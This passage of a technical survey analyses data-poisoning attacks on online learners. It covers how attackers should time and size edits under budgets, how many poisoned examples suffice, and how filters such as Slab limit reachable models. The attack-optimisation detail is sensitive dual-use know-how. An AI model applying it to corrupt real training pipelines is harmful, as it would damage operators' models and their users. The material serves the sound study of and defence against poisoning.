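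The two papers use the word "greedy" for different attacks. In the logistic regression tasks of Zhang and colleagues, the running cost as printed depends on the current model, which the current edit can no longer change, so a greedy attacker minimizes this cost by making no edit. The greedy attacker did slightly better than no attack, however, so the code may have used the next model instead. In the clustering tasks, the running cost does include the next model, but with the same weight as in any other step, as if the edit had no effect after that.

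Margiotta and colleagues also look one step ahead, but they multiply the cost of the next model by a factor $\tilde\gamma$ to account for all later models. The attacker chooses this factor before the attack by simulating streams from past observations and keeping the value that gives the lowest total cost. For a linear learner with large batches, they show that the best long-run value is $D/\eta$, where $D$ is the number of features and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the learner's memory time, roughly the number of steps for which an update influences the weights. With their ten features and learning rate of 0.2, it is 50 steps.

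The table compares the two kinds of greedy attack on the one-weight learner. Its first column gives the factor by which the attacker multiplies the cost of the next model. All the values were calculated rather than measured in experiments.

| Attacker | First edit | Final weight | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Greedy, factor 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 908 |
| Greedy, factor 30 | 2.91 | 0.75 | 376 |
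| Greedy, factor 50 | 4.76 | 0.83 | 415 |
| Greedy, factor 100 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 613 |
| Optimal | 2.48 | 0.83 | 371 |

With a factor of 1, the greedy attack reduces the cost by 9%, close to the 7% in the clustering experiment. With a factor of 30, the same one-step calculation comes within 2% of the optimum. The attack is weak at a factor of 1 because the attacker ignores how long its own edits last, and a single well-chosen factor corrects most of that error. Missing information about future data can't be the cause, because nothing in this problem is random.

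The best factor depends on the attacker's aim. This learner's memory time is 100 steps, and a factor of 100 suits an attacker who cares only about the long run, because it holds the weight where the cost per step is lowest. If future costs are discounted, the same factor makes the attacker spend too much at the start. Margiotta and colleagues assume that the long run dominates and leave attacks under time pressure to later work. They report that greedy edits are usually larger than clairvoyant ones, which fits this pattern.

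So the two sets of results are compatible. An attacker has to account for the lasting effect of each edit, either by planning ahead or by putting a suitable weight on the next model. The second method takes much less computation and can be applied to large networks, where computing a full plan is infeasible. It still has to be calibrated, and for a network that updates all its weights this took so long that Margiotta and colleagues report single runs. Nobody appears to have published a test of a calibrated greedy attack on the ten tasks of Zhang and colleagues.

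### When the number of edits is fixed

The attackers discussed so far can edit every example. In the one-weight problem, the optimal attacker keeps sending 0.83 indefinitely. If it could edit only one example in ten, it would have to send about 8.3 each time to hold the weight at the same average level, and a feasible set might well exclude a value that large. We can therefore infer little from results for penalized edits about what an attacker can do with $K$ edits.

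A hard cap also changes the decision itself. Let $k$ be the number of edits left, and let $V_t(w,z,k)$ be the best expected outcome for the attacker from step $t$ onward. Under the semi-online objective,

$$V_t(w,z,k)=\max\left\{\mathbb{E}\,V_{t+1}(w^{\text{clean}},z',k),\;\; \max_{u\in\mathcal F}\,\mathbb{E}\,V_{t+1}(w^{u},z',k-1)\right\}$$

Here $w^{\text{clean}}$ is the model after an update on the clean example, $w^u$ is the model after an update on the edit $u$, and $z'$ is the next clean example. At the end of the stream, $V_T$ is the attacker's score $f(w_T)$. Once $k$ reaches zero, only the first option remains. Under the fully-online objective, the attacker adds the score of the new model at each step.

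The state now also includes the remaining budget and the number of steps left. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025), which concerns control in general and not poisoning, first adds the lasting effects of past interventions to the state, which removes the dependence on history. It then adds the budget, which doesn't bring that dependence back because the budget changes predictably. For an OGD learner, the current model already contains the lasting effects of past edits, so the attacker needs no separate record of them. But the attacker now needs a plan for every combination of model, example, budget and time, which makes an already difficult problem larger.

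The main difference between a cap on edits and a penalty on edits is that, under a cap, an edit used now is unavailable later. An attacker who faces a penalty can correct a misjudged step by accepting a larger penalty at the next. A capped attacker should edit only if the gain exceeds the value of keeping the edit in reserve, and that value depends on examples that haven't arrived.

Sometimes the attacker needs to know little more than when the stream will end. With constant steps, an attacker with 40 equally strong edits who wants to spoil the linear learner's final model should use the last 40 positions, whatever the examples are. If each update erases 1% of earlier effects and the stream runs 100 examples longer than expected, only 37% of the displacement survives, and the attacker has no edits left to restore it. If the stream stops 40 examples early, it ends before the attacker has made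 any edits.

When some examples are better targets than others, choosing which to attack resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. *Online Adversarial Attacks* adapts this problem to evasion. The attacker watches the first part of the stream without acting, records the values of the $k$ most promising items, and then attacks later items that exceed the lowest of those values. In a long stream, the attacker's expected total is at least 42.7% of what an attacker who could see the whole stream in advance would obtain with two attacks, and at least 47.7% with four.

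These guarantees don't carry over to poisoning because they rely on a fixed target model, where one attack doesn't affect the value of the next. With constant steps, an attacker who wants to spoil the final model would lose little by waiting, but one who wants to spoil every model would miss the most valuable positions.

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, cap the number of training rounds in which an attacker may poison a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from the results of its own actions. In each round the attacker prepares the best available poison and predicts how much it would change the agent's next policy. With $k$ attacks and $m$ rounds left, the attacker uses the poison only if the predicted change ranks in the top $k/m$ of those seen so far. With 30 attacks left for 100 rounds, for example, the change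 must be in the top 30%.

This rule beat random timing in almost all of their tests, which covered four learning algorithms and five simulated environments. It is easy to compute and adjusts to the remaining budget, but it is based only on the immediate effect of an attack. With the linear learner and constant steps, equally strong edits always have the same immediate effect, so they all qualify under the rule. The attacker would therefore spend the entire budget at the start of the stream, where edits have the least effect on the final model. A natural correction for OGD would be to multiply the predicted effect by the share that will survive to the end of the stream.

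### Recent work on limited attacks

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the capped problem, but none appears to solve it for an OGD learner. The attacker in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* can react to the current model but cannot choose which examples to poison. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* works out how to alter a dataset the attacker has already chosen, but not when to use the budget.

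*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) uses nearly the same ranking rule as Sun and colleagues. The target is a system that picks an item for each user, such as a film or a restaurant, and learns from the response. The attacker alters the description of the items and the user. It ranks opportunities by the chance of success, the likely damage and the risk of detection, and gives more weight to avoiding detection as its budget runs low. The attack caused 2.8 times as much cumulative loss as earlier ones, but it differs from them in many ways besides timing, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of timing alone.

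Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, isolate timing more cleanly. They study federated reinforcement learning, where many participants train a shared policy and each sends in updates based on its own experience. A third of the participants are malicious. They build their false updates from selected moments in that experience, and the experiment varies only the selection. In a simulated moon landing, the damage to the final policy, measured in lost reward, was as follows:

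| Moments used | Share of all moments | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 37 |
| Random | 15% | 50 |
| Random | 5.7% | 92 |
| Those where the policy was least certain | about 5.7% | 148 |

At the same rate of intervention, choosing moments by the policy's uncertainty did 61% more damage than choosing them at random. This supports the idea that an attacker can gain from timing without knowing the future, since the policy's current uncertainty is visible at each moment.

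The other rows need more careful reading because they seem to imply that fewer interventions do more harm. Zheng and Chen rescale every false update to the length of an honest one, so using more moments doesn't make the update any larger and may only blur its direction. The share of moments used also results from a fixed uncertainty threshold, not from an edit budget that the attacker has to ration. There is still no published method with a guarantee for an attacker on a single stream who has $K$ edits and must decide on each example as it passes.

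## How damage grows with the budget

The damage an attacker can do depends on what the budget counts. Papers on poisoning limit the attacker in four ways, and results for one limit rarely carry over to another:

- the number of edits, $K$
- the poisoning rate, which is $K/T$ when edits replace clean examples
- the size of each edit, which a feasible set limits
- the total cost, which adds up the sizes of all the edits, usually after squaring them

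Wang and Chaudhuri limit the number and the size. Zhang and colleagues charge for the total and leave the number free.

### A running mean under each budget

The one-weight learner of the previous section moves 1% of the way toward each value it receives, so its estimate is a running mean that gives less weight to older values. Suppose the stream has 1,000 values and the attacker replaces 50 of them with values 10 away from the true mean. Each replacement shifts the estimate by 0.1 when it arrives, and every later update removes 1% of that shift.

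The 50 edits make up 5% of the stream. If they are spread evenly, they shift the estimate by about 5% of 10, or 0.5. If they are placed together at the end, they shift it by $10(1-0.99^{50})$, or about 3.95. If 100 more clean values arrive before anyone uses the estimate, that shift falls to about 1.45. The same block at the start shifts the final estimate by 0.0003. An ordinary average of all 1,000 values would shift by 0.5 in every case.

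A longer stream separates the number of edits from the poisoning rate. The shifts for evenly spread edits are averages over time.

| Placement | 50 edits in 1,000 | 50 edits in 10,000 | 500 edits in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Together at the end | 3.95 | 3.95 | 9.93 |

When edits are spread through the stream, the damage depends on the fraction of the data that is edited, but when they come in a block at the end, it depends on the number of edits. An operator who knows that an attacker controls 0.5% of the data can therefore infer little about the final model without also knowing where in the stream the attacker can place edits.

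Total cost behaves differently again. The next table compares attacks on the stream of 1,000 values.

| Attack | Edits | Total distance | Total squared distance | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 values moved by 10, evenly spread | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Last 50 values moved by 10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 3.95 |
| Every value moved by 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Last value moved by 500 | 1 | 500 | 250,000 | 5.0 |
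| Edits that grow by 1% a step, up to 10 | 1,000 | 998 | 5,000 | 5.0 |

If the budget limits the total distance the edits move values, with no separate limit on the size of each edit, the best attack on the final estimate is one very large edit at the end of the stream. If the budget limits the total squared distance instead, the best attack edits every value and makes the later edits larger, as in the last row.

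### A logarithmic number of edits

The best-known result on the number of edits for logistic OGD is from Wang and colleagues (2019). They assume that the learner accepts any example of length up to $R$, with either label, and that the attacker appends examples after the clean stream. The attacker can then bring the model within $\varepsilon$ of any target $w^*$ with a number of examples that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

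The attack is simple. Let $w_0$ be the model after the clean stream. At each step the attacker sends $x_t=\gamma(w^*-w_t)$ with the label $+1$, so the example points straight from the current model to the target. Substituting this into the OGD update, without a regulariser, gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^* = \left(1-\frac{\eta\gamma}{1+e^{\gamma\,w_t^\top(w^*-w_t)}}\right)(w_t-w^*)$$

The factor in brackets is the share of the gap that remains. The attacker sets $\gamma = R/\|w_0-w^*\|$, or $1/\eta$ if that is smaller, and lowers it only when a single example can finish the job. The exponent can't grow without limit, because $w_t^\top(w^*-w_t)$ never exceeds $\|w^*\|^2/4$. (The published proof uses the looser limit $\|w^*\|^2$.) Each example therefore closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap, as in compound interest run backward, and

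$$K = c\,\log\frac{\|w_0-w^*\|}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough. The theorem as printed has $\|w^*\|$ in place of the initial gap. If the target is the clean model reversed, the gap is twice that length, which adds a fixed number of examples.

The number of examples the attacker needs depends mostly on the constant $c$. For a target of length 1 and a small $R$, $c$ is about $2\|w_0-w^*\|/(\eta R)$, so it grows when the learner takes smaller steps or accepts only shorter examples. With $\eta=0.01$, $R=1$, a clean model of length 1 and the reversed model as the target, the proof gives $c\approx 530$. Coming within 0.1 of the target then takes at most about 1,590 examples, and each further decimal place of accuracy adds about 1,220.

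Computing the updates step by step shows that the attack comes within 0.1 of its target after about 1,200 examples, somewhat better than its guarantee. The attacker needs only about 400 if every example is full length, instead of getting shorter as the gap closes. An attacker who only wants to cause mistakes needs about 160 full-length examples, because every prediction flips once the model passes zero. No attack could reach zero with fewer than 100 examples, because each one moves the model by less than $\eta R=0.01$.

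For most purposes, the number of edits is roughly proportional to the distance the model must move divided by $\eta R$. The logarithm describes the final stage, when the attacker is refining a model that already makes the desired mistakes.

The result also holds only if the attacker can send short examples. Wang and colleagues give a one-weight case with a step size of 1, where the attacker wants to raise the weight from 0.5 to 1. One example with $x=1.629$ is enough. If the learner accepts only $x=10$, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it accepts only $x=20$, at least 551. The model already classifies such long examples with great confidence, so it barely updates on them.

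Wang and colleagues appended 100 poisoned examples (1.2%) to the 8,000-example training set for each of two image tasks, and 200 (2%) to a training set of 10,000 film reviews. When the limit on length was loose, the final model in most cases pointed almost exactly toward the target, the reverse of the clean model. Under tight limits, the same number of examples was not enough, but raising the learning rate to 1 made the attack succeed again, as the formula for $c$ predicts.

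### The race between learning and poisoning

In that attack, no clean examples followed the poisoned ones. Under the fully-online objective, clean examples keep arriving, and the attacker has to undo their effect repeatedly. Wang and colleagues compare two tasks with the same learner, which starts from zero, uses a step size of 1 and accepts examples of length up to 1. In both tasks, the attacker may insert one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, anywhere in the stream.

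In the first task the input is a single number, $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is its sign. The learner is right whenever its one weight is positive. A poisoned example can push a positive weight down to −0.5 at worst, and one clean example then makes it positive again. While the weight is negative, a poisoned example lowers it by at most 0.5 and a clean one raises it by at least 0.5. The attacker therefore needs at least one poisoned example for each error, and errors can't exceed 10% of the clean examples, apart from a possible extra error on the first one.

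The attacker can reach that limit only by starting early. If the attacker inserts a poisoned example after every clean one from the beginning, each poisoned example causes one mistake until the budget runs out. An attacker who waits until after 1,000 clean examples needs eight poisoned examples to cause the first mistake, because the weight has by then climbed to about 6.9.

The second task has 10,000 features. Each clean example has a single nonzero feature, chosen at random, with the value $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is again the sign. Without the attacker, the learner needs only one example to learn each weight, so it makes at most 10,000 mistakes in the first million examples, or 1%. With the attacker, it gets at least half of the first million clean examples wrong, with probability above 0.99.

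The attacker's advantage comes from spreading each poisoned example over many features. After every ten clean examples, the attacker picks 1,000 weights that are zero or positive and sends an example with $-1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about −0.032, in each of those features and the label $+1$. The example has length 1, so the learner accepts it. This poisoned example lowers each of the 1,000 weights by at least 0.0158, for a total of at least 15.8. Each clean example raises only one weight, by at most about 0.52, so ten clean examples add at most about 5.2.

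The attacker never pushes a weight that is already negative, so no weight falls below −0.032, and the sum of the weights can't keep falling. The attacker must therefore often have few weights left to push. Wang and colleagues show that in at least 60,000 of the 100,000 rounds, fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 weights are zero or positive. In those rounds, the learner's expected error rate on clean examples is above 90%.

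Both tasks allow the same poisoning rate and the same size of edit. In the first task, the learner can learn everything it needs from a single clean example, while in the second it learns only one of 10,000 weights from each. The attacker succeeds when a poisoned example undoes more learning than the clean examples between poisoned ones can restore.

Results on real data fell between these extremes. Wang and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of positions in streams of 400 or 1,000 examples and counted mistakes on the rest. Online error was lowest for breast-cancer records, which have 9 features, and highest for film reviews, which have 100. On the film reviews, when the filter was weak, the attacker caused more mistakes than the number of examples it poisoned. The two image tasks had intermediate error despite having 784 features, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the regular structure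 of the images. The number of features is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task is to protect. The four tasks kept the same order when the attacker controlled 20% of the stream.

### Steady states when edits have a price

If training continues long enough, the effects of learning and poisoning can balance, leaving the model partway between the clean model and the target. *Attacks on Online Learners* calculates this point for the attacker described in the previous section, who mixes true labels with the target model's labels and is penalized according to the size of the changes.

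If the target's label makes up a share $a$ of each mixture, a linear learner with squared loss that trains on large batches ends up a share $a$ of the way from the clean model to the target. Call this share the distance $d$, so that $d=0$ means no damage and $d=1$ means the attacker has won completely. Up to a common factor, the attacker pays $Ca^2$ per step for the edits and $(1-d)^2$ for the part of the way still to go, where $C$ is the price of editing. Setting $d=a$ and minimising the sum gives

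$$d=\frac{1}{C+1}$$

The model moves a quarter of the way to the target at $C=3$, half of the way at $C=1$, and two thirds at $C=0.5$. The one-weight attacker of the previous section had $C=0.1$, which moves the model 0.91 of the way. The greedy attack with a factor of 100 settled at the same point because it also optimized only for the long run.

As the penalty on editing, $C$, falls, the learner's distance from the clean model grows smoothly, but its accuracy can drop abruptly. Suppose the target is the clean model $w^{\text{clean}}$ with every sign reversed. The learner then settles at $(1-2d)\,w^{\text{clean}}$, which makes the same predictions as the clean model when $d$ is below one half and the opposite predictions when $d$ is above it. Lowering $C$ from 1.01 to 0.99 hardly changes the weights but cuts accuracy from 100% to 0%. (The formula printed in the paper has this the wrong way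 round, but the text and figures agree with the direction given here.) An operator who watches only accuracy would see nothing wrong until the learner was almost at the threshold.

At the threshold, the altered labels are an even mixture of right and wrong, so they carry no information. An attacker who reversed whole labels at random would have to reverse half of them to bring this learner to the same threshold. That rate is far higher than in the 10,000-feature task, where the attacker could also choose the features.

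#### Smaller batches help the attacker

With batches of $P$ examples and normally distributed inputs, Margiotta and colleagues find that the greedy attack brings the average model to

$$d=\frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C+1}$$

| Price $C$ | Very large batches | $P=10$ | $P=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

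The attacker sees each input before setting its label, so it can make larger edits where they move the learner more. Let $z$ be the input's component along the line from the clean model to the target, scaled to have variance 1. The learner moves along that line in proportion to $z^2$, and the greedy attacker also makes its edits proportional to $z^2$. The average push is then proportional to the average of $z^4$, which is 3 for a normal distribution. If the edits did not depend on the input, this factor would be 1. In a batch, the attacker must use one value of $a$ for all the examples, which averages out the differences between inputs and lowers the factor from 3 to $1+2/P$.

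At $C=1$ and $P=1$, the attacker moves the model three quarters of the way with edits that average a quarter, a factor of 3. With very large batches, edits of one half move it half the way. An attacker who sets a separate $a$ for each label regains the factor of 3 at any batch size, so large batches protect the learner only against attackers who treat the whole batch alike. Small batches also make the model fluctuate around its average, so accuracy falls gradually instead of suddenly.

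#### Reaching only part of each batch

If the attacker can alter only a share $\rho$ of each batch, the formula becomes

$$d=\frac{1}{\frac{P}{\rho P+2}\,C+1}$$

For large batches, the distance is close to $1/(C/\rho+1)$, as if the penalty on editing had risen by a factor of $1/\rho$. With $C=1$ and $P=100$, the distance is 0.50 when the attacker can edit every label, 0.34 when it can edit half of them and 0.11 when it can edit a tenth. The derivation assumes that the attacker ignores the clean examples in the batch.

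It also assumes that labels can overshoot the target. To move the model halfway to the target by altering only a tenth of a large batch, the attacker needs $a=5$, which puts each altered label five times as far from the true label as the target model's label is. If the learner accepts only labels between the true one and the target's, $a$ can't exceed 1 and $d$ can't exceed about $\rho$, so the poisoning rate limits how far the model moves, no matter how large the budget is.

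#### Tests on images

Margiotta and colleagues tested the greedy attack on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST) and cats from dogs (CIFAR-10). On the digits, they trained every weight of a logistic regression with 10 inputs and of LeNet, a small image network. On the cats and dogs, they trained only the last layer of two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, both pretrained on other photographs. Each run lasted 100,000 batches, and altered labels stayed between the true label and the target label.

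In all four models, distance depended on $C$ much as the linear theory predicts, and accuracy collapsed once the constraint on editing was loose enough. The theory therefore seems to describe the shape of the curve well beyond linear regression. Smaller batches again favoured the attacker. The larger networks used weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, so their distance stayed above 0 when there was almost no attack and below 1 when editing was almost unconstrained. The runs with partly clean batches, which used only the digits and logistic regression, matched the formula in general shape.

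### How many edits are enough against any learner

The results so far concern particular learners. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, ask how many edits are enough to defeat any learner at all, provided that the clean data sometimes defeat it by chance. They make the following assumptions:

- The clean examples are independent draws from one distribution.
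- The learner is deterministic, as OGD is.
- The attacker sees the whole training set before choosing its edits.
- Every replacement carries its correct label.
- Without an attack, the learner fails with some probability $\delta$ above zero, where failing can mean, for instance, an error rate above 5%.

Under these conditions, the attacker can cut the learner's chance of success to $\gamma$ by replacing at most

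$$\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}}$$

of the $m$ examples. The next table gives the numbers for an attacker who wants to raise the probability of failure from 10% to 99%.

| Training examples | Edits that are enough | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 53 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 263 | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,628 | 0.26% |

The square root comes from the way random samples vary. For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 coin tosses and fails when more than 5,064 come up heads, which happens about 10% of the time. In 99% of sequences there are at least 4,884 heads, so turning over about 180 coins is nearly always enough to make the learner fail. The theorem extends this to any learner and any kind of failure, though the number of changes needed is slightly larger. For any set of outcomes that isn't extremely rare, a few multiples of $\sqrt m$ changes are enough to move almost any long random sequence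 into that set.

The attacker thus raises the probability of a failure that clean data can already cause. If clean data cause the failure with probability $e^{-100}$, the bound for 10,000 examples rises to about 1,020 edits. In the one-number task of Wang and colleagues, correctly labelled examples can only help the learner, so the failure probability is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers suggests how much the choice of positions matters. In Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, chance decides which examples the attacker may replace, each with probability $p$. They prove that the attacker can raise the failure probability from $\delta$ to about

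$$\delta+\frac{p\,\delta(1-\delta)}{1-p+p\delta}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is a rise from 10% to 11%. They also cite a limit for some failure conditions, about 12.3% for the same numbers, that no attacker of this kind can beat, whatever its computing power. So 1,000 edits at random positions in a stream of 10,000 may achieve very little, while 263 edits that the attacker chooses after seeing the whole stream are enough to make failure almost certain.

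Foresight turns out not to be essential for this. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, give an attack that sees only past examples and the current one and runs in polynomial time. At each example, the attacker estimates how likely the learner is to fail if the rest of the stream is random. If some replacement would raise that probability by at least about $1/\sqrt m$, the attacker makes it. Otherwise the attacker replaces the example only if keeping it would lower the probability. To raise the failure probability from $\mu$ to $\rho$, this attack uses on average at most

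$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

edits. For a million examples, going from 10% to 99% takes at most about 46,000 edits on average, or 4.6% of the stream. With the same number of edits at random positions, the attacker might get no further than 11%.

This gives a weak guarantee to an attacker who has a fixed number of edits and cannot see later examples. The attacker can run the same procedure and stop when the edits run out. By Markov's inequality, capping the edits at ten times the average lowers the chance of success by at most 10 percentage points. But the bound is loose for short streams and rare failures. If the initial failure probability is 1%, the bound exceeds the length of the stream until the stream has more than about 210,000 examples. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends efficient attacks to much smaller initial probabilities, at least for evasion.

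### What a learner can guarantee

Guarantees for the learner usually take the form of a bound on regret, the learner's total loss minus that of one fixed model $u$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(u)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u)\right)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on the clean example, even in rounds where the attacker has changed what the learner sees. Regret therefore measures the same kind of damage as the fully-online objective. If no gradient is longer than $G$ and all models lie within distance $D$ of one another, OGD on clean data has regret of order $GD\sqrt T$. Each false gradient that differs from the true one by at most $G$ adds at most $GD$ to the regret, so $k$ of them add at most $kGD$.

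Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, extend this to models without a size limit. Their learner's regret is of order

$$\|u\|\,G\,(\sqrt T+k)$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no learner can do better in general. The number $k$ can stand for either of two budgets: how many gradients the attacker has changed, or the total size of the changes divided by $G$. The learner has to know $G$ and an upper limit on $k$ in advance. It shortens long gradients and adds an unusual regulariser, so it is not plain OGD. Without such protection, a standard learner for this setting did badly in their simulation when they reversed 20 of 400 gradients. Its weight ran away exponentially from the correct value.

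As long as $k$ is below $\sqrt T$, the attack adds no more loss than ordinary learning does. That allows about 100 false gradients in a stream of 10,000, and 1,000 in a stream of a million. This is consistent with the theorem that a small multiple of $\sqrt m$ edits can make almost any learner fail, because those edits only cause failures that clean data sometimes cause anyway, and such failures are mild for a learner with low regret. If the attacker instead controls a fixed share of a long stream, the bound on the extra loss per example is proportional to that share and does not shrink as the stream grows.

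The length of $u$ explains the difference between the two tasks of Wang and colleagues. A weight of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 in either task. The first task needs only one such weight, so $u$ has length 3. With $G=1$ and one false gradient in ten, the bound on extra loss is then roughly 0.3 per example. In the second task, all 10,000 weights have to be 3, so $u$ has length 300 and the bound rises to about 30. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, so the second bound doesn't rule out a model that is no better than guessing.

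For strongly convex losses, many small edits do less harm than a few large ones with the same total size. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) finds that an attacker who adds an error $c_t$ to the derivative of the loss in each round causes extra regret of order $\sum_t c_t^2$.

Regret doesn't control the final model, which a block of late edits can spoil at little cost to the running total. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) gives a bound for that case. The attacker may replace up to $q$ of the $T$ gradients, after seeing each one but without knowing the future. With high probability, the final model's excess loss is at most of order

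$$\frac{\ell+q}{T}+\left(\frac{\ell+q}{T}\right)^{(p-1)/p}$$

where $\ell$ depends only on the required confidence and $p$, at most 2, describes how heavy the tails of the noise are. The bound depends on the share $q/T$ wherever the edits fall, unlike the running mean, which 50 edits at the end could spoil in a stream of any length.

The learner does this by cutting long gradients down to a fixed length and taking steps that shrink toward zero by the end of the stream. It also makes all its steps smaller when it expects more edits. Together, the $q$ false gradients can move the model by less than $R/128$, where $R$ is the assumed limit on the model's initial distance from the best model. These measures slow learning, and the guarantee is weak in practice. When $p=2$ and the other constants in the bound equal 1, the guarantee improves on leaving the model at its starting point only if $\ell+q$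 is below about four per million examples.

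## What raises the budget an attacker needs

A limit on the length of each example slows poisoning but never prevents it, because a short example can still point in any direction. A filter that also restricts direction can make some target models impossible to reach, however many examples the attacker inserts. Other defences limit how far one update moves the model, or how much the deployed model depends on a few updates. All of these defences can slow learning from clean data, and each works against only some attackers.

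### Filters that restrict direction

Without a regulariser, each OGD update on the logistic loss adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights. A learner that starts at $w_0$ therefore ends at

$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\,y_t x_t, \qquad \alpha_t > 0$$

The sum runs over every accepted example, clean or poisoned. The attacker can influence the multipliers $\alpha_t$ but can't make them negative, so the models the attacker can reach depend on which vectors $yx$ pass the filter.

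Wang and colleagues prove that poisoning is rapid under one condition and impossible under another. Let $w^{\text{clean}}$ be the model after the clean stream and $w^*$ the target.

- **Rapid:** the filter accepts every vector in the direction of $w^*-w^{\text{clean}}$ up to some length. The attacker then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the target with a number of examples that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as under a plain length limit.
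- **Unreachable:** the accepted vectors all lie in a convex set, and the ray from the origin in the direction of $w^*-w_0$ never meets that set. No number of examples then produces $w^*$.

The second condition can be proved by dividing the sum above by the total of its multipliers. This gives a weighted average of accepted vectors, which must lie in the convex set. If the learner had reached $w^*$, that average would also lie on the ray. When the convex set is a half-space that faces away from the target, the model can't get closer to $w^*$ than it was at the start. The result also holds for a regularised learner that starts from zero, since shrinkage only rescales the multipliers.

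Between these conditions, the filter accepts some examples that point toward the target but rejects the short ones, and poisoning can be fast, slow or impossible. In the one-weight case where the attacker wants to raise the weight from 0.5 to 1, the filter might accept only $x=2.5$ with the label $+1$. One such example moves the weight past the target to about 1.06, and the attacker cannot bring it back down.

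#### Three filters

Under the labelling-oracle defence, the attacker supplies only $x$, and a trusted annotator, human or automatic, supplies the label. If the annotator follows a linear rule $u$ exactly, so that the label is the sign of $u^\top x$, then every accepted vector $yx$ has a nonnegative inner product with $u$, and no attack can lower $u^\top w$. But if the annotator mislabels short examples that point toward the target, the attacker can poison the learner quickly. The defence requires a trusted label for every example the learner uses. Wang and colleagues did not test it because they had no suitable labelling functions for their data.

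The distance-to-centroid defence accepts an example only if it lies within a distance $\tau$ of the average example of its class, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$. Suppose the two centroids lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1. With $\tau=0.5$, every accepted vector $yx$ points within 30° of $\mu_+$, so the attacker can only push the model in roughly the right direction. With $\tau=0.9$, the limit widens to 64°. Once $\tau$ exceeds 1, the filter accepts short vectors in every direction, and the attacker can poison the model quickly.

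The Slab defence measures distance only along the line between the centroids. With $\beta=\mu_+-\mu_-$, it accepts an example if

$$\left|\beta^\top(x-\mu_y)\right| \le \tau$$

If $\tau$ is no larger than either $\beta^\top\mu_+$ or $-\beta^\top\mu_-$, no accepted example can move the model in the wrong direction along $\beta$. The attacker therefore cannot reach a target that requires such a move, such as the clean model reversed. The theorem does not rule out all damage, because an accepted example can still have large values in directions orthogonal to $\beta$, which lets the attacker add weight to irrelevant features.

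Slab can keep more clean data than the centroid filter at the same level of protection because it measures distance only along $\beta$. With 50 features that have independent normal noise of variance 1, and centroids on opposite sides of the origin at distance 2 from it, a typical clean example lies about 7 from its own centroid, because the noise in all 50 features adds up. A centroid filter that keeps half the clean examples therefore needs a $\tau$ of about 7, far above the distance of 2 at which short examples in every direction begin to pass. Noise in the other 49 directions doesn't affect Slab, so it can accept everything within two standard deviations of the centroid along $\beta$, which includes 95% of the clean examples, and still block the reversed model.

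#### The clean data behind the filter

Wang and colleagues compute the centroids and thresholds from a separate dataset that the attacker cannot edit, so the attacker can't change the filter, despite knowing it. This is a strong assumption for a service that learns from the public, because an attacker who can edit that dataset can move the centroids, and with them the accepted region.

The filter also needs a good deal of trusted data. The clean sets held 100 medical records, 1,000 images for each of two image tasks, and 5,000 film reviews, which is half the number of reviews in the training stream. If honest data drifts, the operator will need fresh clean examples, or the filter will start to reject good data.

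The budget also depends on the position of the origin. Wang and colleagues subtracted the overall mean from each dataset, which puts the origin between the classes. If both centroids lay on the same side of the origin, as they might with raw word counts, ordinary examples of one class would push the model against $\beta$, and an attacker could send only those.

### What the filters did in experiments

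In the experiments on the final model, Wang and colleagues appended poison to four clean streams, as the table shows.

| Task | Features | Clean examples | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer records | 9 | 400 | 80 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Pictures of bags and sandals | 784 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |

The attacker's target was the clean model with the sign of every weight reversed. The measure of success was the cosine of the angle between the final model and the target, which is 1 for a complete reversal and close to −1 when the attack has no effect. Each filter ran at ten thresholds, which accepted from 10% to 100% of the clean stream.

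Four attackers tried to beat the filters. The first sent examples in a straight line towards the target, and the second chose each example to bring the next model as close to the target as possible. The third used the gradient method of Wang and Chaudhuri to maximise validation loss, and usually did best. The fourth used a method for batch learners and failed because that method ignores the order of updates.

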